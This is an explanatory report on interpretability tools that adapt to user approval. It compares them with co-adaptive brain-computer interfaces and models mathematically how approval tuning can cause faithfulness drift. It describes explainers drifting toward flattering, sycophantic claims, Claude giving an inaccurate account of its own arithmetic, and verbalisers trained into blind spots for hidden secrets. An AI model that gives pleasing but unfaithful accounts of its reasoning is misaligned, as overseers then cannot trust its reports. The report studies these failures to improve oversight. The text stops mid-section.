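# When interpretability tools that adapt to their users mislead them

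## What it means for an interpretability tool to adapt to its user

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what goes on inside AI models and tries to put it in a form people can understand. It is needed because developers train a large network on data rather than writing the rules it follows, and the network learns strategies that they did not choose and often cannot identify. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude takes in words and puts out words, and in between it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to the neural activity of a brain, and both are hard to read.

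An interpretability tool turns the activations of one model, the target model, into something a person can use, though simpler tools work only from the model's inputs and outputs. The result may be a score for each input, an if-then rule, or a diagram that only a trained researcher can follow. Some newer tools produce plain text. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents one that answers questions about activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one that writes a description of each activation.

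An adaptive interpretability tool changes its output in response to feedback from its users, whereas most interpretability tools behave the same way for everyone. Users may give this feedback by rating an explanation, choosing between two versions, or continuing or ceasing to use the tool. Any such measure of how well users like an explanation is an approval signal.

People may like an explanation whether or not it is true. A faithful explanation correctly describes what the target model computes or why it acts as it does. In a short position paper, *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience. Persuasion in this sense is often harmless.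 For example, someone might cut a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a colleague can read it. This makes the tree more persuasive and less faithful, but both people may know that.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where Claude's explanation of its own arithmetic didn't match what happened inside the model. Claude can add 36 and 59 correctly, and when researchers traced the computation, they found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude instead described the method taught in school, which is to add the digits and carry the 1. A reader would probably accept that explanation because the answer is right and the method is familiar. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had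 written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

An interpretability tool tuned on users' feedback has drifted if, over a period of tuning, users' average approval has risen but the tool's faithfulness, the share of its claims that are true of the target model, has not. Because drift is a change over time, a single pleasing but false explanation is not enough to establish it. The definition includes tools whose faithfulness stays flat, because a tool becomes more dangerous to rely on when its users like and trust it much more but it is no more accurate.

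### Three depths of adaptation

Interpretability tools can adapt to their users in many ways. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) notes that earlier research on personalised explanations has adapted their content, form and presentation, and it also adapts the order of the sentences. The risk of drift depends on how directly the user's feedback affects the tool's claims. Feedback can change how the tool presents its findings, which findings it selects, or what it learns to report.

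The shallowest kind of adaptation changes only how an explanation is presented. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a standard method first explains a prediction, such as a patient's risk of diabetes, and a language model then writes up the explanation as prose. The user's comments change only four settings, each between 0 and 1: how technical the text is, how long it is, how deep its analysis goes, and how far it recommends action. After each comment, the system shifts the settings by a fifth of the change the comment seems to call for. A separate program compares the figures in the draft with those in the original explanation and checks that the draft mentions every feature that would have to change for the prediction to change. If the draft fails, the program sends it back for rewriting, up to ten times.

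So the user can make the text simpler but cannot make the system report a different number. This protection has limits. Vineis and colleagues assume that the underlying explanation is reliable, and the program checks the prose against that explanation, not against the target model. The depth setting ranges from statements about single factors to accounts of how factors interact, and a sentence about an interaction may contain no number to check. An optional module links supporting claims to published literature, but a medical paper about diabetes provides little evidence about the network.

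Selection goes further, because here feedback decides what the user gets to see. Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, explain a neural network's decision with if-then rules, all of which fit the case and agree with the network's prediction. There are usually too many to read. The user therefore ranks a few, and the system works out a set of weights that reproduces the ranking and uses them to score the rest:

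score = (weights of the features the rule mentions) + *w*₁ × support + *w*₂ × confirmation − *w*₃ × complexity

A rule's support is the share of cases that fit both its conditions and its conclusion. Its confirmation measures how much more common the conditions are among cases with that conclusion than among other cases, and its complexity is the number of conditions. In the worked example, the network classifies a tissue sample as benign, and about 16 rules cover the case. Two of these rules have almost identical statistics, with support of 0.194 and 0.196. After a simulated user ranked ten rules, one of the two came third and the other eleventh. The third-placed rule mentions cell size and normal nucleoli, which the user was inferred to favour, while the eleventh mentions cell shape and bare nuclei, which the user was inferred to favour less or not at all.

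Nothing in that ranking is false. But Greco and colleagues observe that preferences often centre on the features a user already considers relevant, and no term in the score measures whether the network's computation actually runs through the features that a rule names. A doctor who believes that cell size matters will see rules about cell size, each of them consistent with the network's output, and may come away surer that the network works the way doctors do. To find the error someone would have to look at the rules that the system ranked low. (The experiments used simulated users with random preferences, so they cannot tell how often this happens with real ones.)

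In the deepest form of adaptation, feedback changes the model that writes the explanations. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, studied explanations meant to help readers judge whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post. In one arm of the study, they collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations, trained a second model to predict which explanation people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for tuning the explainer. People then preferred the tuned explanations to untuned ones 62.2% of the time. Yet readers given the tuned explanations recognised AI-written posts less than half the time, no more often than readers given no explanation, though they did do better on posts by humans. The study shows how completely approval can shape an explainer's content when nothing checks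 that content, but it does not demonstrate drift in an interpretability tool, because it measured readers' decisions and not faithfulness to any model's internals.

Deeper adaptation is riskier because it is harder to check. A reworded explanation can be compared with the original, and a selected rule with the rejected ones, but once tuning has changed the explainer's weights, there may be no unaltered version of the finding. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained target models to use a secret word internally, such as "leaf" or "moon", without disclosing it, and then trained verbalisers on those models' activations. In the setting with the clearest effect, a verbaliser trained on an ordinary model gave the exact secret word 94% of the time, one trained on a model with a different secret 71%, and one trained on a model with the same secret only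 35%. Simple classifiers could still detect the word inside the verbaliser that failed to name it. The cause was the training data, and user approval played no part. But if ordinary training can give a tool a blind spot for exactly the thing an auditor wants to find, there is little reason to assume that training on users' reactions would leave its reports intact.

### The comparison with brain-computer interfaces

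Engineers of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) have worked for decades with machines that adjust to a person while the person adjusts to them. A BCI records brain activity, often from someone who cannot move or speak, and an algorithm called the decoder turns it into an output such as a cursor movement or a word on a screen. The user sees how far the output missed and tries something slightly different on the next attempt. With practice, the brain produces activity that the decoder handles better. Many decoders also update themselves from the user's recent activity. In a review of the field, *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023) use the term co-adaptation for when user and decoder learn at the same time, each in response to the other.

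An adaptive interpretability tool has most of the same parts.

| Part | Brain-computer interface | Adaptive interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | The user's brain | The target model |
| Signal | Recorded neural activity | Activations |
| Decoder | Algorithm that maps activity to commands or words | Tool that maps activations to an explanation |
| Feedback to the user | Cursor movement or text | The explanation on the screen |
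| What tunes the decoder | The user's activity, corrections and ratings | The approval signal |
| User learning | Producing activity the decoder can read | Learning what to ask and how to read the answers |
| Who knows the right output | The user | Nobody, in most cases |

The analogy fails in the first and last rows. A BCI user is the source of the signal and knows what the output should have been. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with paralysis who used a speech BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours. He rated each decoded sentence, and the researchers told him to mark it "correct" only if it was exactly what he had tried to say, down to the difference between "cat" and "cats". Sentences he confirmed went into the decoder's training data. Of 183,060 sentences, the system decoded 53.3% entirely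 correctly, he repaired another 12.9% himself, and 26.1% were mostly correct.

These ratings are a kind of approval signal, but the man was comparing the text with what he had meant to say, which only he knew. Tuning a decoder on such ratings therefore tends to make it more accurate. The researchers could also test the system without relying on his opinion, by asking him to say sentences they had put on a screen. Word accuracy in this test exceeded 99% in the best sessions. Accuracy was less consistent in free conversation, and his ratings reflected this because he could tell when the decoder got his words wrong.

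The user of an interpretability tool is in a much weaker position. The signal comes from somebody else's "brain", and the user consults the tool precisely because they do not know what the target model computed. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can directly check whether its own verbaliser describes an activation accurately, since nobody knows what the activation encodes. Some errors are still easy to spot. In one case the verbaliser reported that a text contained phrases like "Wearing my white jacket", and anyone with the text could see that it did not. This is a confabulation, a fluent claim that nothing in the target model or its input supports. A confabulated claim about the model's reasoning, for instance that it was planning a rhyme or suspected a test, looks the same, but the user cannot check it against the text. A user who gives it a thumbs up is reporting that it sounds right,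 and may not notice if the claims they approve become less accurate.

Interpretability tools also differ from BCIs in what changes when the user learns. When a BCI user learns, the signal itself changes, and the decoder can adapt in turn. The user of an interpretability tool usually cannot change the activations under study by practising. Instead, the user gets used to the tool's way of describing things and learns which questions bring satisfying answers. That may be real progress in understanding or only familiarity, and the user could find it hard to tell which.

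### Three views and what divides them

Some researchers conclude that tools should adapt to the user. Madduri and colleagues hold that adaptive decoders can serve a wider range of people than fixed ones. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for AI, in which a model explains itself in conversation while working out what its user knows and misunderstands. The user's replies become part of the method, a condition they call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". They acknowledge that this makes evaluation difficult and that the approach is less suited to high-stakes safety work, particularly where a model may be deceptive.

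Others expect the tool's explanations to drift toward what users already believe. Herman argues that people understand and trust explanations that fit their expectations, so when those expectations are mistaken, evaluation by users will at some point reward agreement with the mistake. The remaining view is that developers should instead train the tool on the target model, with an anchor, which is a part of the training objective that they compute from the target model and that users' opinions cannot change. Anthropic does this by scoring a description on how well a second model can rebuild the original activation from it.

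The disagreement comes down to three questions that experiments can address. The first is how much of people's improvement with an adaptive tool comes from the tool's adjustments and how much from their own learning. If most of it comes from their learning, the case for adaptation is much weaker. The second is whether users notice when a tool fails, in particular when its output no longer depends on the signal at all. If they reliably do, their feedback can correct the tool, and drift is much less of a concern. The third is whether, when developers tune explanations for approval, approval rises without accuracy in practice, or the two rise together often enough that an anchor would add little.

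## The case for letting tools adapt to their users

Supporters of adaptive tools can point to brain-computer interfaces. Engineers used to fit a decoder once, before the user controlled anything with it, and these decoders often worked less well than hoped. Decoders that kept adjusting during use did better. People also have to learn to work with explanations, so it seems reasonable to tune explanation tools during use as well.

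### How a decoder adapts during use

Engineers call the older procedure open-loop training. The user moves, or imagines moving, while a machine records their brain activity and no cursor responds. The engineers then look for the statistical relationship between the real or imagined movement and the brain activity. Madduri and colleagues report that a decoder's accuracy on such recordings does not necessarily predict how well it performs in use.

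One reason is that users who see a cursor respond notice its errors and correct for them, which produces brain activity that the recording never contained. Another is that a decoder fitted to arm movements needs adjusting for a cursor. *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* (Shanechi, Orsborn and Carmena, 2016) notes that brain activity can relate differently to the movements of a natural arm and those of a BCI cursor. Ease of control matters as well as accuracy. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023), a review, reports that people and animals perform better when the device moves like a familiar physical object, even if engineers have to give up some accuracy on the recordings.

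Closed-loop decoder adaptation fits the decoder during practice instead. Engineers start with a rough decoder, perhaps fitted to imagined movement, and ask the user to steer a cursor to a target. Because they chose the target, an algorithm can infer which way the user was trying to move. It compares that inferred movement with the one the decoder produced and changes the decoder's parameters to shrink the difference. The cycle repeats as the user practises with the updated decoder. *Advances in Neuroprosthetic Learning and Control* (Carmena, 2013) describes SmoothBatch, an algorithm that updates the decoder every one to two minutes. It improved control quickly however poor the starting decoder was. This matters for paralysed people, who cannot make the natural movements that engineers often use to fit a first decoder.

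### What adaptation has achieved

The clearest gain from adaptation is a short set-up. *A Co-Adaptive Brain-Computer Interface for End Users with Severe Motor Impairment* (Faller, Scherer and colleagues, 2014) tested an adaptive system on 22 people, 20 of whom had never used a BCI of this type. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity while they either imagined moving a hand or relaxed. The system calibrated itself in under five minutes without an expert, then kept recalibrating. Over 24 minutes of training, it worked better than chance for 18 of the 22. Control was still rough, with an average peak accuracy of 68.6% on a task where guessing would give 50%.

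Adaptation also keeps a decoder working as the recorded signals change from day to day, and sometimes within minutes. Madduri and colleagues describe a study of a person with tetraplegia who had a 128-channel implant. For more than six months, researchers carried the adapted decoder over from one day to the next instead of starting again each time. The participant came to control a cursor without daily recalibration and later added a mouse click without losing that control. *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics*, a 2026 review, concludes that everyday use of such devices will require continuous recalibration.

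Madduri and colleagues also argue for adaptation on grounds of access. In the 1940s, designers built aircraft cockpits around pilots' average measurements, and the cockpits fitted no individual pilot well. The solution was to make cockpits adjustable. The reviewers see a similar problem in fixed interfaces, and note that more than 40% of people with upper-limb prostheses abandon them, partly because the devices are hard to use.

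Adaptive decoders do not work for everyone either. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Fully Automatic Co-Adaptive … Brain Computer Interface* (Acqualagna, Botrel and colleagues, 2016) reports that an estimated 20–50% of people cannot deliberately produce the brain rhythm that one common type of BCI relies on. In earlier, smaller studies, some people who had not gained control with the standard procedure did so within one session when the decoder adapted from the first trial. Acqualagna and colleagues then recruited 168 beginners for a fully automatic version. Most of the 151 whose data they analysed reached high accuracy, but about 22% still lacked efficient control. Madduri and colleagues suggest that these users may have been unable to change the brain signals that the decoder used as input, in which case adjusting the decoder would not have helped.

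Neither trial had a comparison group that used a fixed decoder. The trials show that adaptive systems can work, but not how much of the success came from the decoder's adjustments and how much from the users' own learning. Madduri and others studied this problem in a 2026 experiment.

Both teams also deliberately gave beginners flattering feedback, because early failure frustrates people. In Faller and colleagues' system, a bar grew when the decoder recognised the right mental state, and nothing appeared when it was wrong. In the first three runs of the larger trial, the cursor could move toward the correct target but never toward a wrong one. The flattery did not distort the decoders' training, because the software updated them from the instruction it had given ("left", "right" or "relax"), not from how the user felt about the result. So an adaptive system can encourage its users without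 learning from their pleasure, as long as something else supplies the right answer.

### When a fixed decoder would do as well

In theory, the decoder may not need to adapt at all. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, treat the user and the decoder as two halves of one problem. Let *x* be the cursor position the user intends and *y* the recorded brain activity. The user's half is an encoder, *A*, which turns intention into activity. The decoder's half consists of *F* and *G*, which combine the new activity with the previous estimate to give a new estimate, *x̂*:

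*y*ₜ = *A* *x*ₜ + noise

*x̂*ₜ = *F* *y*ₜ + *G* *x̂*ₜ₋₁

The goal is to find the *A*, *F* and *G* that minimize the average squared difference between *x̂* and *x*, with a penalty on encoders that a brain could not plausibly produce. (Without the penalty, the best solution would have neurons firing infinitely fast.) Co-adaptation is one way to search for this minimum. The user improves *A*, the algorithm improves *F* and *G* to suit it, and the two keep alternating. But a computer can run the same search in advance. Engineers can then give the user the final *F* and *G* and keep them fixed, so that only the user has to learn. If the model's assumptions hold, co-adaptation cannot do better than this.

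Merel and colleagues tested whether people could learn such a decoder. Four volunteers moved their arms in front of a motion sensor, and the movements drove simulated neurons. In one condition, raising and lowering the right hand gave a clean signal and moving it sideways gave a noisy one, so the precomputed decoder relied mainly on vertical hand movements to move a cursor left and right. After a few minutes of free practice, the volunteers generally reached more targets with the precomputed decoders than with ones fitted to their natural movements. The experiment shows that people can learn an unnatural decoder quickly, at least for a cursor that moves along a single line. But both kinds of decoder were fixed, so the claim that co-adaptation could do no better rests on the mathematics.

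The mathematics requires engineers to know what the user is trying to achieve and what the user can learn, and they often know neither. Merel and colleagues reply that co-adaptive systems depend on the same knowledge, though less explicitly, because a badly chosen update rule can stop the user from learning.

A fixed decoder also needs a stable signal. Brain implants rarely provide one, but AI models usually do, because their weights normally do not change between releases. One of the main reasons for adaptive decoders therefore does not usually apply to AI models. A new release may require someone to refit the interpretability tool to the new activations, but they can do this without users' feedback on the explanations.

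When the user and the decoder both learn, their corrections can also add up and overshoot. Suppose the cursor lands 10 cm to the right of the target. The user aims 10 cm further left, the decoder shifts its output 10 cm left as well, and the cursor lands 10 cm to the left of the target. On the next attempt, both correct to the right and overshoot again. In this simplified case, if the user corrects a fraction *a* of each error and the decoder a fraction *b*, each round multiplies the error by 1 − *a* − *b*. Either learner alone could remove the error in one step by correcting all of it, but if both do so, the error switches sides every round and never shrinks.

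Real systems are more complicated but have related problems. Madduri and colleagues cite models of brain-computer interfaces that become unstable when the decoder's learning rate does not suit the user's, and an experiment in which people struggled to control an interface that adapted rapidly. They propose treating the user and decoder as players in a game, each minimizing its own objective. The outcome they settle into can depend on which adapts faster and on their objectives, so a stable outcome is not necessarily the best one available.

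The timing of updates therefore matters. Dadarlat and colleagues report that retraining a decoder from scratch every day disrupts the user's learning, but that with occasional adjustments users develop much the same skill as with a fixed decoder. Carmena suggests adapting the decoder until the user reaches a certain level, then fixing it while the brain learns to use it. The same schedule would suit an interpretability tool. Users can learn what a verbaliser's phrase "the model suspects a test" tends to mean in practice only if the tool keeps using it the same way. Freezing the tool would also give auditors a single version to examine.

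### A model that teaches its user

Agentic interpretability, proposed by Kim and colleagues, relies more on teaching than on control. It has three components. The model takes the initiative, for example by offering an unrequested clarification or suggesting what to look at next. The conversation runs over many turns. The model and the user each build a picture of the other, so that the user gets better at anticipating what the model will do. The model's picture of the user may be as simple as remembering that they know nothing about gravitational waves, or it may be an explicit map of their knowledge.

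Without such a picture, Kim and colleagues argue, a model can meet the user's needs only by luck or by explaining everything at length. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks they can't quite manage alone but can with guidance. A teacher has to know the pupil to find such tasks. Researchers have already taught chess grandmasters new concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that talks. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and then set puzzles that lead step by step to an idea no human player has had.

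The strongest argument against judging a tool on faithfulness alone is that a diagram of a network's computation can be entirely correct and still leave most people with no idea what the network is doing. If interpretability is meant to help people understand AI models, its tools have to work for users who differ in what they know. Kim and colleagues add that the need for adaptive tools will grow, since models may come to rely on concepts that humans have no words for.

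They also acknowledge that conversation is an inefficient route to a complete explanation and may miss important behaviour, so they think direct inspection of a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. Even cooperative models often cannot accurately explain their own behaviour, as Claude's account of its arithmetic illustrates. A model's representation of its user may also change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

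Kim and colleagues do see one use for talking to a model that might be deceptive. In what they call "open-model surgery", researchers would question a model while disabling or amplifying parts of its network, and check whether its explanations fit the effects. The evidence would come from the interventions, so it would not depend on whether the researchers found the explanations satisfying.

Two people with different backgrounds will have different conversations with the same model, and small changes in wording can change the course of one person's conversation. This makes results hard to reproduce and controlled comparisons hard to run. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development, but accept that the final test has to involve real people. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment of its own.

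### Explanations timed to the user's trust

Adapting to a user's state of mind can help, according to experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms, each solving 30 problems in a row with advice from an AI. For each problem, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors whose trust was low rejected correct AI diagnoses 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise.

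The researchers compared three conditions, with 30 people per condition answering science questions and 20 doctors per condition making diagnoses. The first group never saw an explanation, the second always saw a short argument for the AI's answer, and the third saw one only when their latest trust rating was below 5. The main measure was under-reliance, or how often people who had first disagreed with the AI stuck to their own answer when the AI was right. When trust was low, the explanations in the third condition reduced under-reliance by 13–31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10–19%.

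Showing an explanation every time helped less and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who were always shown explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting explanations. When trust was above 8, the researchers gave reasons why the AI might be wrong, which reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23%. When trust was low, they also tried showing a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, but this had little effect.

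The results held up when a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the advice on the science questions. Under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% when users' trust was low, and acceptance of wrong advice fell from 56.4% to 42.4% when it was high.

This is good evidence that adaptation can improve decisions, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. The main experiments used a simulated AI. A random draw decided whether its answer was right, and a separate language model, GPT-4o, wrote the explanations, so there was no reasoning behind the answers for the explanations to describe.

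The study's most useful evidence for adaptation is that its system responded to users' trust without trying to raise it. The system followed a rule the researchers had set in advance, and when trust was high, it worked to lower that trust by showing users the case against its own answer. A tool tuned for approval would be unlikely to do this. A developer can build a tool that adapts to its users without rewarding it for pleasing them.

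The system did have two advantages that most tools lack, since participants reported their trust after every problem and learned the correct answer each time. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interactions alone, their methods were poor at detecting when it was low or high. They also warn that developers could use a model of a user's trust to manipulate that user.

### What the feedback has to contain

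In all the successful experiments described above, somebody knew the right answer. The BCI researchers told the user which target to aim for or which movement to imagine, and Srinivasan and Thomason had the answer key. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* (De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi, 2020) states that adapting decoders of this kind may not be feasible when the user's goal is unclear and engineers cannot reasonably estimate it.

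Users of an interpretability tool usually have no such answer. Adapting to them will bring the same benefits only if they approve of faithful explanations more often than unfaithful ones, including when they cannot check them. That is plausible when a claim has visible consequences. An engineer who fixes a bug on a tool's advice, for example, will find out whether the fix worked. Such a preference for faithful explanations is much less plausible when the claim is about a hidden plan or motive.

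The feedback must also be detailed enough to learn from. Dadarlat and colleagues report that subjects can learn some BCI tasks from continuous feedback but not from success or failure alone. That finding concerns brains, but tuning a tool with a thumbs up has the same weakness. If an explanation makes five claims and one is false, a thumbs up does not show which four are right.

Kim and colleagues suggest a more informative test. After talking with the model, the user predicts how it will behave on new examples, such as which responses it will judge to be good, and researchers score the predictions against what the model does. Developers could tune a tool on those scores instead of on ratings. The feedback would then depend on the target model's behaviour, though still not on its internal computation. For example, a user who believed Claude's inaccurate account of carrying the 1 would still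 correctly predict its answer to 36 + 59.

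## The case that tuning to approval produces drift

Herman warns that tests which rely on people's judgement will tend to favour persuasive explanations over descriptive ones, which are more faithful to the target model. Methods that score well with users get published and copied, so a whole field can adapt to the tastes of its test subjects without anyone intending it or tuning a tool on ratings. Some researchers also count agreement with users as a merit in itself. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists plausibility as a desirable property and gives the example of expecting a model to focus on what a human would. A developer who scores a tool this way will mark it down for correctly reporting that the model focused on something else. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an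 ethical issue, since an explanation can convince people whether or not it is faithful.

Two small models, invented for this report, help show when a preference for convincing explanations turns into drift. Their numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and do not come from data.

### Keeping the explanation that users like best

Suppose a tool writes 16 explanations of the same decision and keeps the one with the highest rating. Each explanation has a faithfulness, *F*, and a level of satisfaction, *S*, which is how good it feels to read. The rating is

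*R* = *aF* + *bS*

where *a* and *b* are the weights that users give to each. *F* and *S* both have a variance of 1, so changes in them are in standard deviations. The correlation between them is *r*, which is negative if the more satisfying explanations tend to be less faithful.

Whether selection helps or harms depends on the covariance between *F* and *R*, which is *a* + *br*. The *a* is what users contribute by rewarding faithfulness directly, and *br* is the side effect of rewarding satisfaction. If the sum is positive, keeping the best-rated explanation raises faithfulness on average. Selection lowers faithfulness only if *a* + *br* is below zero. If *F* and *S* follow a normal distribution, the size of the change is

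average change in *F* = *m*(*a* + *br*) / √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*abr*)

where *m* is how far the best of the group exceeds the group's average, in standard deviations. For 16 candidates *m* is about 1.77. Swapping *a* and *b* in the top line gives the change in *S*. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.9, so that users give satisfaction three times the weight of faithfulness, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Change in faithfulness | Change in satisfaction |
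|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.22 | +1.71 |
| 0 | +0.56 | +1.68 |
| −0.33 | 0 | +1.66 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | +1.67 |

The last two rows show drift. Satisfaction rises by almost the same amount in every row, so a developer who measured only satisfaction could not tell whether a tool was improving or getting worse.

The second row shows that drift is not inevitable. Even users who care mostly about satisfaction will slowly make the tool more faithful, as long as satisfying explanations are no less faithful than others. If users give faithfulness more weight than satisfaction, selection cannot lower faithfulness, because *r* is never below −1. The danger is greatest when users cannot judge faithfulness, so that *a* is zero, as is likely for claims about a hidden plan or motive. Faithfulness then stays the same if *r* is zero and falls if *r* is even slightly negative.

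The same rule applies when developers adjust the tool's weights instead of picking from a list. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when developers gently tune a language model on human preferences, the change in any trait of its responses is roughly proportional to the covariance between that trait and the reward. Strong tuning can move the trait in the opposite direction, because a few responses with very high rewards may come to dominate. Tuning also has less effect if the model nearly always gives the same kind of response, because there is then little variation to work on.

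In the normal model, adding candidates moves faithfulness further in the same direction. With 100 candidates and *r* = −0.5, it falls by 0.47 instead of 0.33. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a more general version of this result for a goal and an imperfect measure of it. It also finds that the correlation between measure and goal vanishes among the very highest scores, even where selection is still improving the goal. So among a tool's highest-rated explanations, the ratings would be a poor guide to which were the most faithful.

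### How much users reward faithfulness

Psychologists have found only a weak link between how satisfying an explanation is and what people learn from it. *Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) reports five studies in which people received answers to questions such as why some stars explode. People were more satisfied when they felt they had learned more, but there was "only tenuous evidence" of a connection between satisfaction and actual learning, as measured by multiple-choice questions or free recall. Earlier research had shown that people prefer explanations padded with unhelpful technical detail from a more basic science, and the feeling of having learned also accounted for this preference.

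Beginners may not notice when an explanation is wrong. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, showed 149 trainee teachers one of two short videos about force. The videos had the same visuals and narrator, but one taught the mistaken idea that moving objects store force and stop when it runs out. Both groups were equally confident that they had understood. On a test scored from 0 to 1, the group that saw the wrong video averaged 0.50 for correct knowledge and 0.65 for misconceptions, while the other group averaged 0.63 and 0.35.

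The wrong video did not leave people more confident. The researchers had expected it to, because stored force fits the everyday experience of a bicycle that slows down when the rider stops pedalling. The result suggests that *a* is close to zero for beginners, who did not penalise the error but showed no sign of preferring it.

Satisfaction can also rise while the content stays the same. *The Message or the Messenger* reports an experiment that made an expert witness's explanation more satisfying without materially changing what the witness said. Mock jurors then saw the witness as more of an expert, and that perception predicted verdicts in line with the testimony. In the milder form of drift, a tool would learn to do the same, gaining approval and influence with no change in faithfulness.

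### When the truth is less satisfying

Tuning to approval reduces faithfulness only if satisfying explanations tend to be less faithful than others. Limited space is one reason they might be, since a short paragraph cannot hold both a complete account of a computation and a tidy story about it. For example, an accurate explanation of Claude's arithmetic has to describe two parallel paths and how they combine, while the false one needs only the phrase "carry the 1".

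Another reason to expect drift is that accurate explanations can be surprising. Models often rely on features that people would not think of, and sometimes on features that the models should not use. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can answer wrongly and still faithfully explain its reasoning. Such an explanation will probably look bad. If a network judged a scan by a label in the corner, a doctor may reject an accurate explanation as absurd, even though the fault is in the network's reasoning.

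The correlation also depends on the users. People with firm expectations find an explanation satisfying when it agrees with what they believe. If they are right, the satisfying explanations will be the faithful ones, and tuning to approval will improve the tool. If they are wrong, *r* will be negative, so tuning to approval would do the most damage on the questions where users have the most to learn.

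Experiments have not settled how often this happens. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports that people found explanations with conflicting parts useful, even though the explanations did not improve their accuracy. The researchers suspected that participants were focusing on the parts that supported their existing beliefs, but did not find strong evidence of it. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that when answers to programming questions kept closer to a textbook, people were no more satisfied and no more inclined to think the answers correct. The correlation between faithfulness to the source and approval therefore looks closer to zero than negative.

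Tuning to approval may push a tool toward agreeing with users on some questions and toward correcting them on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer, and scored agreeing and correcting responses with reward models, which are programs trained to predict what people prefer. Agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions, and correcting responses scored higher on the rest. A tool could therefore get worse on about a third of the questions while its average across all of them still looked good.

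They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, since that person may hold the misconception behind the question. With most adaptive tools, the same person would ask for an explanation and then approve or reject it.

### When the user learns as well

The selection model treats users' tastes as fixed, but people also learn from the tool. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to assess loan applications, and an interpretability tool estimates how strongly an applicant's postcode influenced a decision, on a scale from 0 to 10. The true value is 10. The tool's estimate, *e*, starts at 8, and the loan officer's belief, *B*, starts at 2. The officer approves of explanations that fit this belief, so each round of tuning moves the estimate toward it at a rate α. The officer also reads the explanations and moves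 toward the estimate at a rate η:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ + α(*B*ₜ − *e*ₜ)

*B*ₜ₊₁ = *B*ₜ + η(*e*ₜ − *B*ₜ)

With α = 0.3 and η = 0.1, the estimate falls to 6.2 after one round and the belief rises to 2.6. The gap between them shrinks by 40% in every round, and after ten rounds it is below 0.04. The quantity η*e* + α*B* never changes along the way, so the starting values determine where the two meet:

(η*e* + α*B*) / (η + α) = (0.1 × 8 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.4 = 3.5

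This formula does not include the postcode's actual effect on the decision, so the officer's value and the tool's would both still have been 3.5 even if the postcode had played no part.

The process would look like a success to the officer. The explanations have become easier to accept, and the officer's error has fallen from 8 to 6.5, but the tool's error has grown from 2 to 6.5. If the developers had frozen the tool at the start, the officer's belief would eventually have reached 8, with an error of 2. A study that compared only the officer's beliefs before and after would show an improvement but not the larger one that tuning prevented.

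Brain-computer interfaces avoid this outcome because the user knows what they intend, and that intention defines what counts as an error. Madduri and colleagues describe a linear model by Müller and others in which the user and the decoder adapt at the same time to reduce a shared cost. Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, proves that an adapting decoder will very probably beat a fixed one if, roughly, the adapting pair's total error plus a margin for chance is less than the lowest expected error of a user with the fixed decoder. The proof holds even if the decoder has no access to the user's intention. The loan officer, however, does not know the postcode's influence, so the process can reduce disagreement without reducing error.

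### What an anchor changes

An anchor adds a pull toward the truth. Let κ be its rate and *T* the true value:

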